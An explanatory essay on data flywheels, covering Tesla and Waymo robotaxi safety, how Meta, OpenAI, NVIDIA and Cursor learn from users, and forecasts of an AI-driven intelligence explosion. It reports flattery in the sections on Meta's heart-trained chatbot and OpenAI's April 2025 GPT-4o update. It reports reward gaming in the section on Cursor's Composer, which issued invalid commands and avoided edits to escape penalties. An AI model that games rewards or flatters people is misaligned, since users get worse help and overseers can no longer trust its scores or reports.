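Tesla began its robotaxi service in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and safety monitors. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cites a crowd-sourced tracker that put the fleet at more than 1,300 cars by December 2026. The fleet includes the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, which carries passengers in Austin and Dallas and will start in Miami on 10 December. Tesla hasn't said whether the ten million miles include trips with a monitor on board.

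Tesla has also passed Waymo in registered driverless vehicles in Texas, by 1,507 to 1,321 in mid-November, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半*, 2026). But a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. By the end of the month, riders had recorded seeing only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs registered in Texas (Hale, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, 2026).

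The safety evidence is much stronger for Waymo. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent body, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of any kind that a person would normally report to the police. This last reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, though on few miles. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) add that Waymo's cars stay on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

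IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for any other company because none of them published their mileage. Tesla released its first robotaxi safety report in October 2026. According to a short machine-written item, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), the robotaxis had no injuries or airbag deployments over about 3.1 million miles, where human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments. If those estimates are fair, the result is unlikely to be luck, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 2% chance of no airbag deployments and a much smaller chance of no injuries. But we can learn almost nothing about serious injuries from 3.1 million miles, because at the rate Waymo uses for human drivers, people would cause fewer than one serious-injury crash over that distance.

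Later reports are less favorable to Tesla. Its Cybercabs had eight crashes in the two months after they entered service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four happened in driverless service at about five miles an hour or less, and the two that injured people happened in faster tests with a driver, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a pseudonymous critic of Tesla, found five cases in federal crash reports where remote operators had intervened, and argued that crashes were rising faster than miles driven.

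### Why more data did not bring the first service

Tesla should have won the race easily if the amount of data decided it. Its supporters can reply that Tesla and Waymo were attempting different tasks. Waymo combines cameras with radar and with lidar, which measures distances using laser pulses, and it gives its cars detailed maps. Tesla's Autopilot relied mainly on eight cameras, without lidar or such maps, InsideEVs reported in 2019. A Tesla therefore has to learn to judge from images how far away a truck is, while a Waymo can measure it.

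This is a good reason not to treat the race as a clean test of the value of data. But it also implies that a company can replace a lot of data with better equipment. In the model of loop strength, lidar and maps lower the overall error level, k, as neural networks did in translation. Waymo makes the stronger claim that cameras alone are not enough for safe driverless service at scale. Tesla's taxis have weakened that claim since January, though they haven't yet driven enough miles to refute it.

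Maps also made Waymo's task smaller. A few cars can map a city, and the software then has to work only there. Tesla was trying to build a system that could drive anywhere, so a fleet spread over the whole country should be more useful to it. *Cybercab Scale-up* (Paxton, 2026) describes Tesla's strategy as a bet that end-to-end learning will let it expand to new cities faster than Waymo. As some evidence that this could work, Paxton notes that Wayve, which takes a similar approach, once drove through 90 cities in 90 days. So far, though, Tesla's taxi service has also spread city by city, mostly in states with few restrictions, and it still covers fewer places than Waymo's.

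Tesla may have a cost advantage in the long run, because cameras are cheap and it builds its own cars. It plans to expand its factory near Berlin to make up to a million Cybercabs a year, with production starting in 2029. But if Tesla overtakes Waymo this way, much of its lead will come from manufacturing, so the size of its fleet will be weak evidence for the flywheel.

The best reply is that Tesla is now catching up fast. Its taxis had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor by 22 July 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*) and passed one million about six weeks later (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). They were driving about 100,000 miles a week over that period, and more than five times as much by mid-October. In Austin, Tesla's best week came to 438,000 miles, compared with Waymo's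 average of 406,000 in the spring. Musk said it "was never a real contest", but Lambert pointed out that the comparison used a single week in one city and a Waymo figure that was four months old.

Customers' data may well have made this growth possible. Miles would grow this way if the flywheel were useless until the software could drive alone, and very valuable afterwards. But they would also grow this way if Tesla had just got its software approved and was adding cars as fast as it could build them. More miles therefore don't show that the software is learning faster. To show that, Tesla would have to publish how many serious mistakes each version makes per mile on comparable roads, and how much worse the same version does when trained on a tenth of the data.

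## 2022–2026: chatbots and coding agents learn from use

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, its model had already learned from an enormous amount of public text, so OpenAI, unlike Waymo, didn't have to send people out to collect examples. By April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Their conversations gave OpenAI a vast record of how people used its product, but they have proved difficult to learn from.

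Users supply only part of what a chatbot learns from. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. It starts with a model trained on public text, trains it on ideal answers written by people or existing models, and then uses reinforcement learning. The score for each answer combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Of these three, only the last requires users. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check correctness by comparing an answer with a known solution or running the code. OpenAI did not publish how much each signal contributes.

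### Why a chat is a weak signal

In He and colleagues' search logs, people clicked on a result in about 70% of searches. Chatbot users give feedback far less often. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, put a heart on about one message in 1,000. Follow-up messages are more common, but they rarely contain praise. *WildReward* (2026) used a language model to sort users' follow-up messages in 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Only 1% were positive. Some users also complained when the model had correctly refused a sensitive request.

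A chatbot usually gives one answer, so a thumbs-up doesn't show that the answer was better than any other, whereas a click on the third search result is evidence that it looked better than the two above it. After a thumbs-down, developers have to guess whether the answer was false, too long or just unwelcome. A driver who takes over from Autopilot, by contrast, demonstrates the right action within seconds. People also often ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they can't check the answer, like a reader who can't check a translation. When Han and colleagues trained a model to predict hearts, it was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

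*CharacterFlywheel* found other biases in Meta's data. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the chatbot's final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so a model trained on thumbs would favor long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. The mix of positive and negative reactions varied by type of conversation, such as romantic role-play or image requests, so a model could predict reactions from the type without learning anything about quality.

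A user's written reply contains more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, since people sometimes explain what was wrong. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on such replies and improved them, including on reasoning tasks. But it used a fixed set of old conversations in its experiments and only proposed training continuously on new ones.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

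Han and colleagues ran one of the clearest tests of how deployment data can change a chatbot. They first trained a reward model on a million examples from Meta AI to predict whether a user would give a response a heart. They checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts Meta had seen when it tested those versions on users.

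Meta then trained three chatbots that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts. The training also rewarded all three for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. Meta assigned users to the three chatbots at random, and each chatbot answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million messages | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
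|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,100 | 4% lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 16% lower | 2.8% |

The larger weight brought 28% more hearts, far more than chance would explain. The smaller one brought 9.7% more, though the true gain could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. Both versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart, because people often left one at the end of a conversation. The version with the larger weight therefore started ending conversations for no reason, and repeatedly said goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish. This is called reward hacking, where a model gets a higher score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

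### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

*CharacterFlywheel* describes a loop that Meta ran for much longer, on AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta made seven versions of the model before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by April 2025, or about one every five weeks. It ran a week-long A/B test of each of the eight, randomly assigning users to the new version or the current one. Seven of the eight increased both how regularly and how much people used the characters, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively.

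Paid annotators provided most of the judgement in this loop by ranking different responses to situations from users' conversations. Meta trained its main reward model on those rankings. It also predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or keep talking, but used those predictions only to help select training examples, because optimizing for them directly invited reward hacking.

The gains also include improvements that didn't come from users' data. Letting the characters make pictures on request raised regular use by 1.7% over a text-only version. In the report's most impressive quality figure, the share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, but this mostly happened before launch. The rate was already down to 7.5% by the seventh version, which Meta had achieved mainly with annotators and internal testers.

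One experiment comes closer to isolating the value of deployment data. Meta trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, people who used the model trained on fresh prompts used it 10.6% more, and regular use was 1.6% higher. The difference was about as large as the gain from a successful new version. But it shows only the value of fresh data over old data, because Meta didn't test a model trained without any users' conversations.

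Other results suggest that the data go stale quickly. A reward model trained on rankings up to 23 September 2024 matched annotators' preferences 72.5% of the time on that month's batch, but only 57.2% of the time on the batch of 18 October (chance is 50%). Training on the October batch brought accuracy back to 72.1%. So part of each round of data collection and training probably went into keeping up with changes in the conversations rather than improving the model.

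The twelfth version failed. Its win rate was 70.7% under the reward model for user traffic, well above the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% under a second reward model trained on internal conversations. Regular use barely changed, and the amount of use fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded that it had pushed training into regions where the reward model was unreliable. It now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning, and so deliberately limits how far one turn of the loop can go.

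### Three months of complaints at NVIDIA

Most companies have far fewer users than Meta. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025), Shukla, Knowles and colleagues studied an assistant that answers NVIDIA employees' questions. More than 30,000 people could use it, but only about 800 did in a typical week. Users left 1,224 ratings in three months, 495 of them thumbs-down. They asked about 2,000 different questions a week, so they left very roughly one rating for every 20 questions.

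The researchers looked for two kinds of mistake. The assistant sends each question to one of seven specialised parts, and it chose the wrong one in 26 of the 495 cases. For example, it sent a question about how many vacation days Canadian staff get to the part that lists public holidays. In the 250 cases they reviewed by hand, the researchers also found ten errors where the assistant misread a question when rewording it for the search.

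For the routing problem, they combined 32 corrected examples with questions that had received a thumbs-up, and trained a small model on part of this set. It chose the right destination 96% of the time, the same as the original model, which was nearly nine times as large. It took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26. For rewording, they gave four of the errors to a very large language model, which generated 5,000 artificial examples. A small model trained on most of these got 77.5% of the rest right, compared with 73.8% for the original.

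This was useful engineering but weak evidence for a flywheel. The routing model became cheaper and faster without becoming more accurate, and the rewording test used artificial questions. The comparisons took place offline, so they don't show whether employees got better answers. The two kinds of mistake accounted for only 8.5% of the complaints. Working through the rest would have needed much more human review, and NVIDIA's privacy rules limited which questions and answers the team could store.

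### The update that flattered people

OpenAI had plenty of user ratings. In April 2025 it prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Other changes in the update included better use of memory and fresher data.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the expert testers' impressions and released the update.

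The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift. It didn't publish a version of the update without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

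A small example shows how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9 (all numbers here are invented). If the thumbs have a weight of w and the main reward has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are

candid: 0.8 − 0.5w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

The candid answer gets the higher score when w is below 0.25. At w = 0.2 it scores 0.70 against 0.66, and at w = 0.3 it scores 0.65 against 0.69. A modest change in w can therefore reverse which kind of answer training encourages, even though the main reward is still higher for the candid answer.

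The A/B test couldn't catch this because it relied largely on the same kind of evidence. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them, and it will then score well when the company tests it on similar ratings. A feedback loop improves whatever it measures, so if it measures the wrong thing, having more users makes the problem worse. Google had paid raters as an outside check on Navboost. OpenAI had expert testers, but it overruled them. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block releases over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

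### Why code gives better feedback

A programmer usually learns fairly soon whether code works, whereas a flattered chatbot user may never find out that the advice was bad. Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* lists the signals: whether code compiles, whether tests pass, and whether a developer accepts a change or rewrites it. A rewrite is especially valuable because, like an edited translation, it contains the correct answer. When an agent works for hours before handing over its work, its developers get feedback less often, but the user judges a complete result.

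Passing tests is a strong signal, but a company can get it without customers by building thousands of practice tasks and letting a computer score the results. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this is still the main way to train coding models, including their own. The practice tasks can reproduce a programmer's computer very closely, but the programmer's behavior is much harder to simulate. Deployment data are valuable mainly for showing what people want from an agent, such as when it should ask a question and which changes they will keep.

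### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor first trained on live use with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Each suggestion gets an immediate verdict, because the programmer either accepts it or doesn't. Jackson and colleagues call the method "highly effective" for Tab, without giving figures. In 2026 Cursor extended it to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands:

1. Cursor puts the current version of Composer into service and records how programmers respond.
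2. It converts billions of tokens (pieces of text) from these interactions into rewards. An edit that stays in the code counts in Composer's favor, and an annoyed follow-up counts against it.
3. It adjusts the model's weights (its parameters).
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing important got worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

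The whole cycle takes about five hours. The speed matters because the data then come from the model Cursor is training, or a nearly identical one. Meta's experiment with fresh and old prompts independently supports using a short cycle.

In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the rate at which edits stayed in the code rose 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These are real but small improvements to a product that already worked.

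Composer also found ways to game its rewards. Cursor had been throwing out examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail and so avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Later the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It would have edited less and less if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

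Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because real users want their work done and each trick ends up as a bug report. That is plausible for code, but it depends on users noticing the tricks and on the company measuring something besides the reward. Many people who used GPT-4o in April 2025, for example, presumably liked being told they were right and so didn't see it as a problem.

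GitHub uses feedback less automatically for the edit suggestions in Copilot, its coding assistant. It trains dozens of candidate models a month to address problems that developers report, varying the training data and the underlying model. Part of the training data comes from larger models. GitHub tests each candidate offline, in trials by its own staff and in A/B tests on users. Users therefore help GitHub choose between models, much as searchers helped Google choose between ranking formulas, but engineers still decide what to try next.

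### Permission to train on conversations

Companies also need permission to use what people type, as they did with voice recordings. On 28 August 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that the company would train its Claude models on consumers' chats and coding sessions unless they declined. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) noted that Anthropic had previously done so only for people who had switched the setting on. Existing users had until 8 October to choose, and after that they had to choose before they could continue. Anthropic keeps the data of those who allow training for five years, compared with 30 days for those who don't.

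The change covers free and paid personal accounts, including their use of the coding agent Claude Code. It does not cover Anthropic's services for businesses, governments and schools, or companies that build Claude into their own products. Business contracts often forbid the supplier from training on the customer's data, because customers don't want their code or plans to appear in a model their competitors also use.

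In the model of loop strength, a fixed share of users opting out lowers m, the constant that sets how fast data arrive, which slows the loop without changing its gain. Business contracts may weaken the loop more. If better models mainly attract companies whose data can't be used for training, use and revenue can grow quickly while the supply of training data hardly grows, and a, the response of data to quality, falls towards zero.

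### What changes when a chatbot "learns"

Except for Cursor's, these loops improve a model only every few weeks or months. Continual learning would let a model keep learning from its work after release and retain what it learns. By late 2026 several products were on sale under that name, but most of them don't change the model's weights.

| What changes | Example | Who benefits | State in late 2026 |
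|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | A chatbot's memory of past chats | One user or team | Common |
| Instructions | An agent's prompt, revised after failures | One product or company | Spreading, often with human approval |
| Weights, in batches | Cursor's Composer | All its users | A few products |
| Weights, during use | Google's Titans and HOPE | Nobody yet | Research |

Companies freeze the weights of leading models when they release them, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026). When Claude seems to remember someone, the software has looked up stored text from earlier chats and added it to what the model reads. Similarly, *When Memories Get Good* points out that a model that runs out of room in a long task writes a summary for a later run to continue from.

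The notes an assistant keeps about a user make it more useful only to that user, like the thermostat that learns one household's habits. To use these notes for a data flywheel, a company would have to pool the contents of its users' notes, which again raises the question of permission.

Companies have good reasons not to let weights change freely. Training a network on something new can overwrite what it knew before (catastrophic forgetting), and malicious users could teach it bad behaviour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* adds that a company can delete a harmful document from a database, but has no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

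Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones, or by freezing the model and training a small set of extra weights on top, as NVIDIA did. Google's researchers have gone further with Titans, which has a small memory module that updates its own weights when it reads something surprising, and HOPE, which has some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. But HOPE's largest version had only 1.3 billion parameters, and Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the approach was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, March 2026) still described large pretrained models as "fundamentally limited" in continuous operation.

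By September, Gradient Flow had counted more than 20 startups built around some form of continual learning. It found that memory and revised instructions were already coming into use because they are cheap and easy to undo. It expected routine weight updates to start with high-volume work that has clear feedback. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of Engram, one of these startups, explain that they want to give each team its own model, with the team's knowledge trained into the weights.

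Composer is the closest of these products to learning on the job, because its weights can change several times a day in response to use. But Cursor pools many programmers' interactions and tests the updated model before swapping it in. If a programmer corrects Composer, the same version will be just as likely to make the mistake an hour later, unless the correction is still in the text it reads.

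### Which loops have ignited

Only one of these products has clearly reached ignition:

| Product | Best evidence | Ignition |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI characters | Repeated A/B tests, and one comparing fresh with old user prompts | Between July 2024 and April 2025 |
| Cursor Tab | The company's statement that live training worked | Probably 2025, but not documented |
| Cursor Composer | An A/B test with gains of 2–3% in quality | Loop running, substantial share not shown |
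| GitHub Copilot's edit suggestions | User feedback and A/B tests guide engineers | Not documented |
| Meta AI | One experiment that increased hearts | No |
| NVIDIA's assistant | Offline tests of two components | No |
| ChatGPT | User ratings were one reward among several | Not documented |
| Claude | Permission to train on consumers' chats | Not documented |

For Meta's characters, the lag from public launch was at most nine months, much shorter than for web search. But the loop improved engagement, which isn't the same as ability. The seventh version, which Meta had tuned for engagement before launch, scored 50.5% on a standard mathematics test, while the Llama model it started from scored 68.0%. On a basic programming test, the seventh version scored 66.6% and the Llama model 86.0%.

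Composer matters more to a forecaster because its users reward finished work. To establish ignition in Composer, Cursor would have to compare its gains from live use with its gains from simulated tasks over the same period. The extra 2% of edits that survived in one test could add up to a great deal if each month's training produced the same gain again, or to very little if the first few weeks captured most of what the model could learn from programmers' reactions.

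ChatGPT has by far the most users of any product in the table, but the best-documented case of it learning from them is an update that OpenAI withdrew after four days. User ratings may well have improved other versions, since OpenAI says they are often useful, though only a published comparison could show by how much.

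## 2023–2026: the argument over deployment and takeoff

Learning from use has so far improved chatbots and coding agents modestly. Some forecasters expect it to drive takeoff once AI systems can learn on the job as people do. Others expect AI to become superhuman mainly by doing AI research inside the companies that build it, and to learn most other jobs afterwards. Forecasters in the first group should watch for when models begin to retain what they learn from their work, and those in the second should watch how much AI speeds up its own development.

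### Takeoff through deployment

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, argued in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that language models can't improve with practice as people do. Patel imagined teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away and giving written notes to the next beginner. However good the notes become, no beginner will play well on the first attempt. Chatbots have the same problem because they can carry almost nothing but notes from one session to the next. Patel therefore still hired people for tasks at which a model's first attempt was decent, because the people improved.

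Models that could learn on the job would have an advantage over people, because their copies could pool what they learned. If some copies worked as accountants and others as film editors, one model could end up with the experience of both. Patel calls the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", and thinks such a model might soon become a superintelligence even without further progress in algorithms. This pooling of experience would be a data flywheel covering the whole economy. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

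In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed reaches a similar conclusion by asking where the training data would come from. He argues that models get good at what they can practise, and that for most tasks AI companies have nothing for them to practise on. Code is an exception because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most other jobs, the web contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the job, so training on it is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed suggests imagining how slowly coding models would have improved if the internet had never existed, and thinks most tasks are in that position now.

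Reed argues that more efficient learning wouldn't solve this, because a model can't learn from data that don't exist. Simulations wouldn't either, since a company can't tell whether a simulated skill works in reality. Test scores can mislead even in programming. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which the software's maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI-written code fixes that passed a benchmark's tests. An isolated AI company might therefore raise its scores without getting better at real work. The title of Reed's essay refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

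Reed also argues, more speculatively, that even a perfect simulator would lack information about which of two new products customers will prefer, because nobody knows this until the customers have chosen. Lehman similarly argued that clicks show which brand of toothpaste people want, which may not be clear from the text of web pages.

The weakest part of Reed's case is the step from "the data do not exist" to "companies must deploy AI to get them". People already do nearly all of these jobs, and a company can pay to record them. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service using mostly data from drivers it had hired. Reed acknowledges that AI companies could recreate parts of the economy themselves, but expects this to be slow and expensive. The argument is stronger for tasks in which other people react to the AI, because recordings of human negotiators don't show how people bargain with a machine.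 x.ai's founder made the same point about arranging meetings.

### Patel's changing view of the leader's advantage

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, didn't expect the company with the most users to pull away from its rivals, even if deployment drives takeoff. The first thousand copies of an AI consultant would each learn a lot from their work, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth copy might see almost nothing new. Patel also expected continual learning to arrive in stages over five to ten years. One company would release a crude version, and its rivals would work out how it was done and improve on it. Earlier supposed flywheels, such as users' engagement with chatbots, had done very little to reduce competition.

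By August 2026 Patel expected the advantage of being ahead to grow. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, the best model will attract the most users and the hardest work, and will learn more from them. Companies will therefore want to release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June. Had the model been capable of continual learning, that delay would have meant losing four months of learning from customers. Customers will also find it hard to switch models, because doing so will be like firing an employee who has spent months getting to know the organisation.

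These two views are partly compatible, because returns can diminish while a lead lasts, as happened in search. A rival can also copy a method for continual learning within months but still lack the experience the leader has gathered with it.

For the leader to pull further ahead, though, a small advantage in quality has to bring in many more users. High switching costs make that less likely because they keep rivals' customers from leaving, as well as the leader's own. In the model of loop strength, they lower a, the users' response to quality. Lock-in could therefore make the leader very profitable while weakening its flywheel, except among customers who haven't yet chosen an AI model.

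### Forethought's case for research first

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, defends the other account. It divides future progress into three phases. First, AI matches people at AI research. Next comes a software intelligence explosion, in which automated researchers rapidly improve AI's algorithms while the stock of chips grows only slowly. Finally, AI learns the other jobs in the economy. The explosion would produce learning methods that need as few examples as a person does, so companies could collect the data for each job in a few months.

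Forethought considers three kinds of data that could run short:

| Kind of bottleneck | What is missing | Expected effect on the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data like the data a company already has | Little, because better software gets the same ability from less data |
| Quality | Better demonstrations of skills already in the data | A slowdown once AI passes the best human experts |
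| Coverage | Examples of skills absent from the data | A slowdown once AI starts inventing new techniques |

The quality problem arises because companies now rely on people who are better than the model to improve its data. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once AI is better than every expert, it has to make better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about each problem for much longer than usual. That is harder than copying experts, although a model can already learn more than any human demonstration contains by practicing on tasks with checkable answers.

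The coverage problem is less obvious. Today's models understand the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, because millions of tutorials, posts and programs explain or use it. The original paper alone would have taught them far less. If automated researchers replace the Transformer with something new, no comparable body of material will exist for its successor. AI might then be as good as people at using existing techniques but worse than them at using the ones it invented, until it had written enough material about them itself. Forethought calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax".

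Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long, and it expects AI to automate most work in competitive industries within the following year. It is less confident about the phase before the explosion, when missing data might significantly delay automating AI research, because companies have plenty of code but few records of how researchers decide what to try next.

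The claim that the explosion would still accelerate depends on the loss of human examples slowing each step by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still speeds up. But if the slowdown compounds, so that the second step takes 2.25 times as long and the third 3.4 times, every step takes 18 months and progress no longer accelerates. Forethought argues that losing human examples makes every later step harder by roughly the same amount. That is plausible, but nobody can measure it before AI passes the best experts.

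Patel finds the whole sequence implausible. People have spent most of a century looking for an algorithm that learns as a person does, and Patel doubts that automated researchers would find it while lacking learning abilities that children have. Forethought answers that AI could match human researchers through speed, numbers and knowledge while still needing more examples than they do. In a reply to the 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly expected full automation of AI research to come before AI matched the best people at learning on the job. One of the forecasters behind AI 2027 replied that faster research would bring flexible learning forward, and gave even odds that AI would have it by the end of 2028.

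### Would the learning methods transfer?

Forethought's argument depends on methods developed on digital tasks also working on real-world ones. Trained networks generalise badly (one trained on chess can't play Go), but the methods used to build them can transfer. The method behind AlphaZero, a game-playing system, worked for both games, and the Transformer spread from text to sound, images and robot control. Forethought adds that evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savannah, yet people now use that same ability to learn string theory. An AI company could do better than evolution because it could deliberately test whether its methods transfer to new tasks.

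Speech and driving support part of this, because Whisper and Waymo's motion model both work much like language models. But sharing that design didn't remove the need for data. Whisper still needed hundreds of thousands of hours of audio, and Waymo's model needed many more examples for its size than a language model does. Forethought needs a stronger result, in which a method that learns from few examples in programming also does so in a field like nursing.

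AlphaZero is also an easy case because it had exact rules to practise with and a clear winner at the end of each game, which most jobs lack. Reed doubts that researchers working only in a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems. Forethought proposes developing a method on coding and mathematics, then testing it on very different digital tasks, such as World of Warcraft and obscure government computer systems, and on a few real jobs. A method that failed on the unfamiliar software would probably not work on a hospital ward either.

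The record so far gives Reed some support. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of public methods and data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given test result by a factor of 12.0, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. The experiment may understate what the methods contributed, because it used tiny training runs and some methods help only in large ones. Forethought accepts that much of what forecasters count as progress in algorithms may have come from better data. If data quality also becomes harder to improve, forecasts of an explosion, including its own, have been too aggressive.

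### Would companies share their data?

In both accounts, AI eventually needs records of how people do their jobs. Forethought calculates that if a thousand people in a job wore cameras and recorded their screens, they would produce more than 300 years of experience for AI to learn from within four months. It is harder to say whether their employers would allow this. A company's private knowledge may be its main advantage over competitors, and AI suppliers currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

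Forethought gives two reasons to expect this to change. AI trained on a company's records could earn far more across the economy than the company could alone, so an AI developer could offer more than the company's expected future profits. If the company still refused to sell, the developer could train a version for that company's use only. Some executives would hold out for more money or want to keep running their business, and employees might resist training their replacements. But once one firm in a competitive industry has adopted AI, the others will find it hard to refuse.

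Patel expects AI companies to use rewards and threats to get customers to allow training on their sessions. They could subsidise customers who agree, especially for sessions of difficult and valuable work, and keep the best models from those who don't. The threat is credible only if no rival offers an equally good model without that condition.

Private versions of a model would also undermine the flywheel. If each firm's model learns only from that firm, no single model learns from every job. If firms sell their records instead, the records become commissioned data, which a developer can buy without having many users.

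If customers refused to let AI models learn from their work and pool the results, the intelligence explosion in Patel's deployment account couldn't start. In Forethought's sequence, the explosion happens inside an AI company, which doesn't need anyone's permission to record its own researchers, so customers' refusal would mainly delay the spread of AI to other jobs.

### The research loop's threshold

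Automating AI research doesn't guarantee an explosion. New ideas get harder to find, and the improvement from each round of research may be too small to speed up the next. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expresses this with a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing. If research input doubles twice while efficiency doubles three times, r is 1.5.

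Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. If S is efficiency, R is the total research done so far and c is a constant, then

S = R^r

dR/dt = c·S = c·R^r

This has the same form as the equation for a data flywheel, with r in place of the loop gain, ab. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

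| r | Compared with the previous doubling | Next two doublings, if the first takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 12 and 24 months |
| 1 | Equally long | 6 and 6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 4.2 and 3 months |

As with the loop gain, progress accelerates above 1 and slows down below it.

The threshold could be higher than 1 if research also needs experiments. If thinking and experiments matter equally, doubling the number of AI researchers without doubling the number of experiments raises effective research input by only about 41%. In that case r would have to exceed 2, unless better algorithms also reduced the compute each experiment needs.

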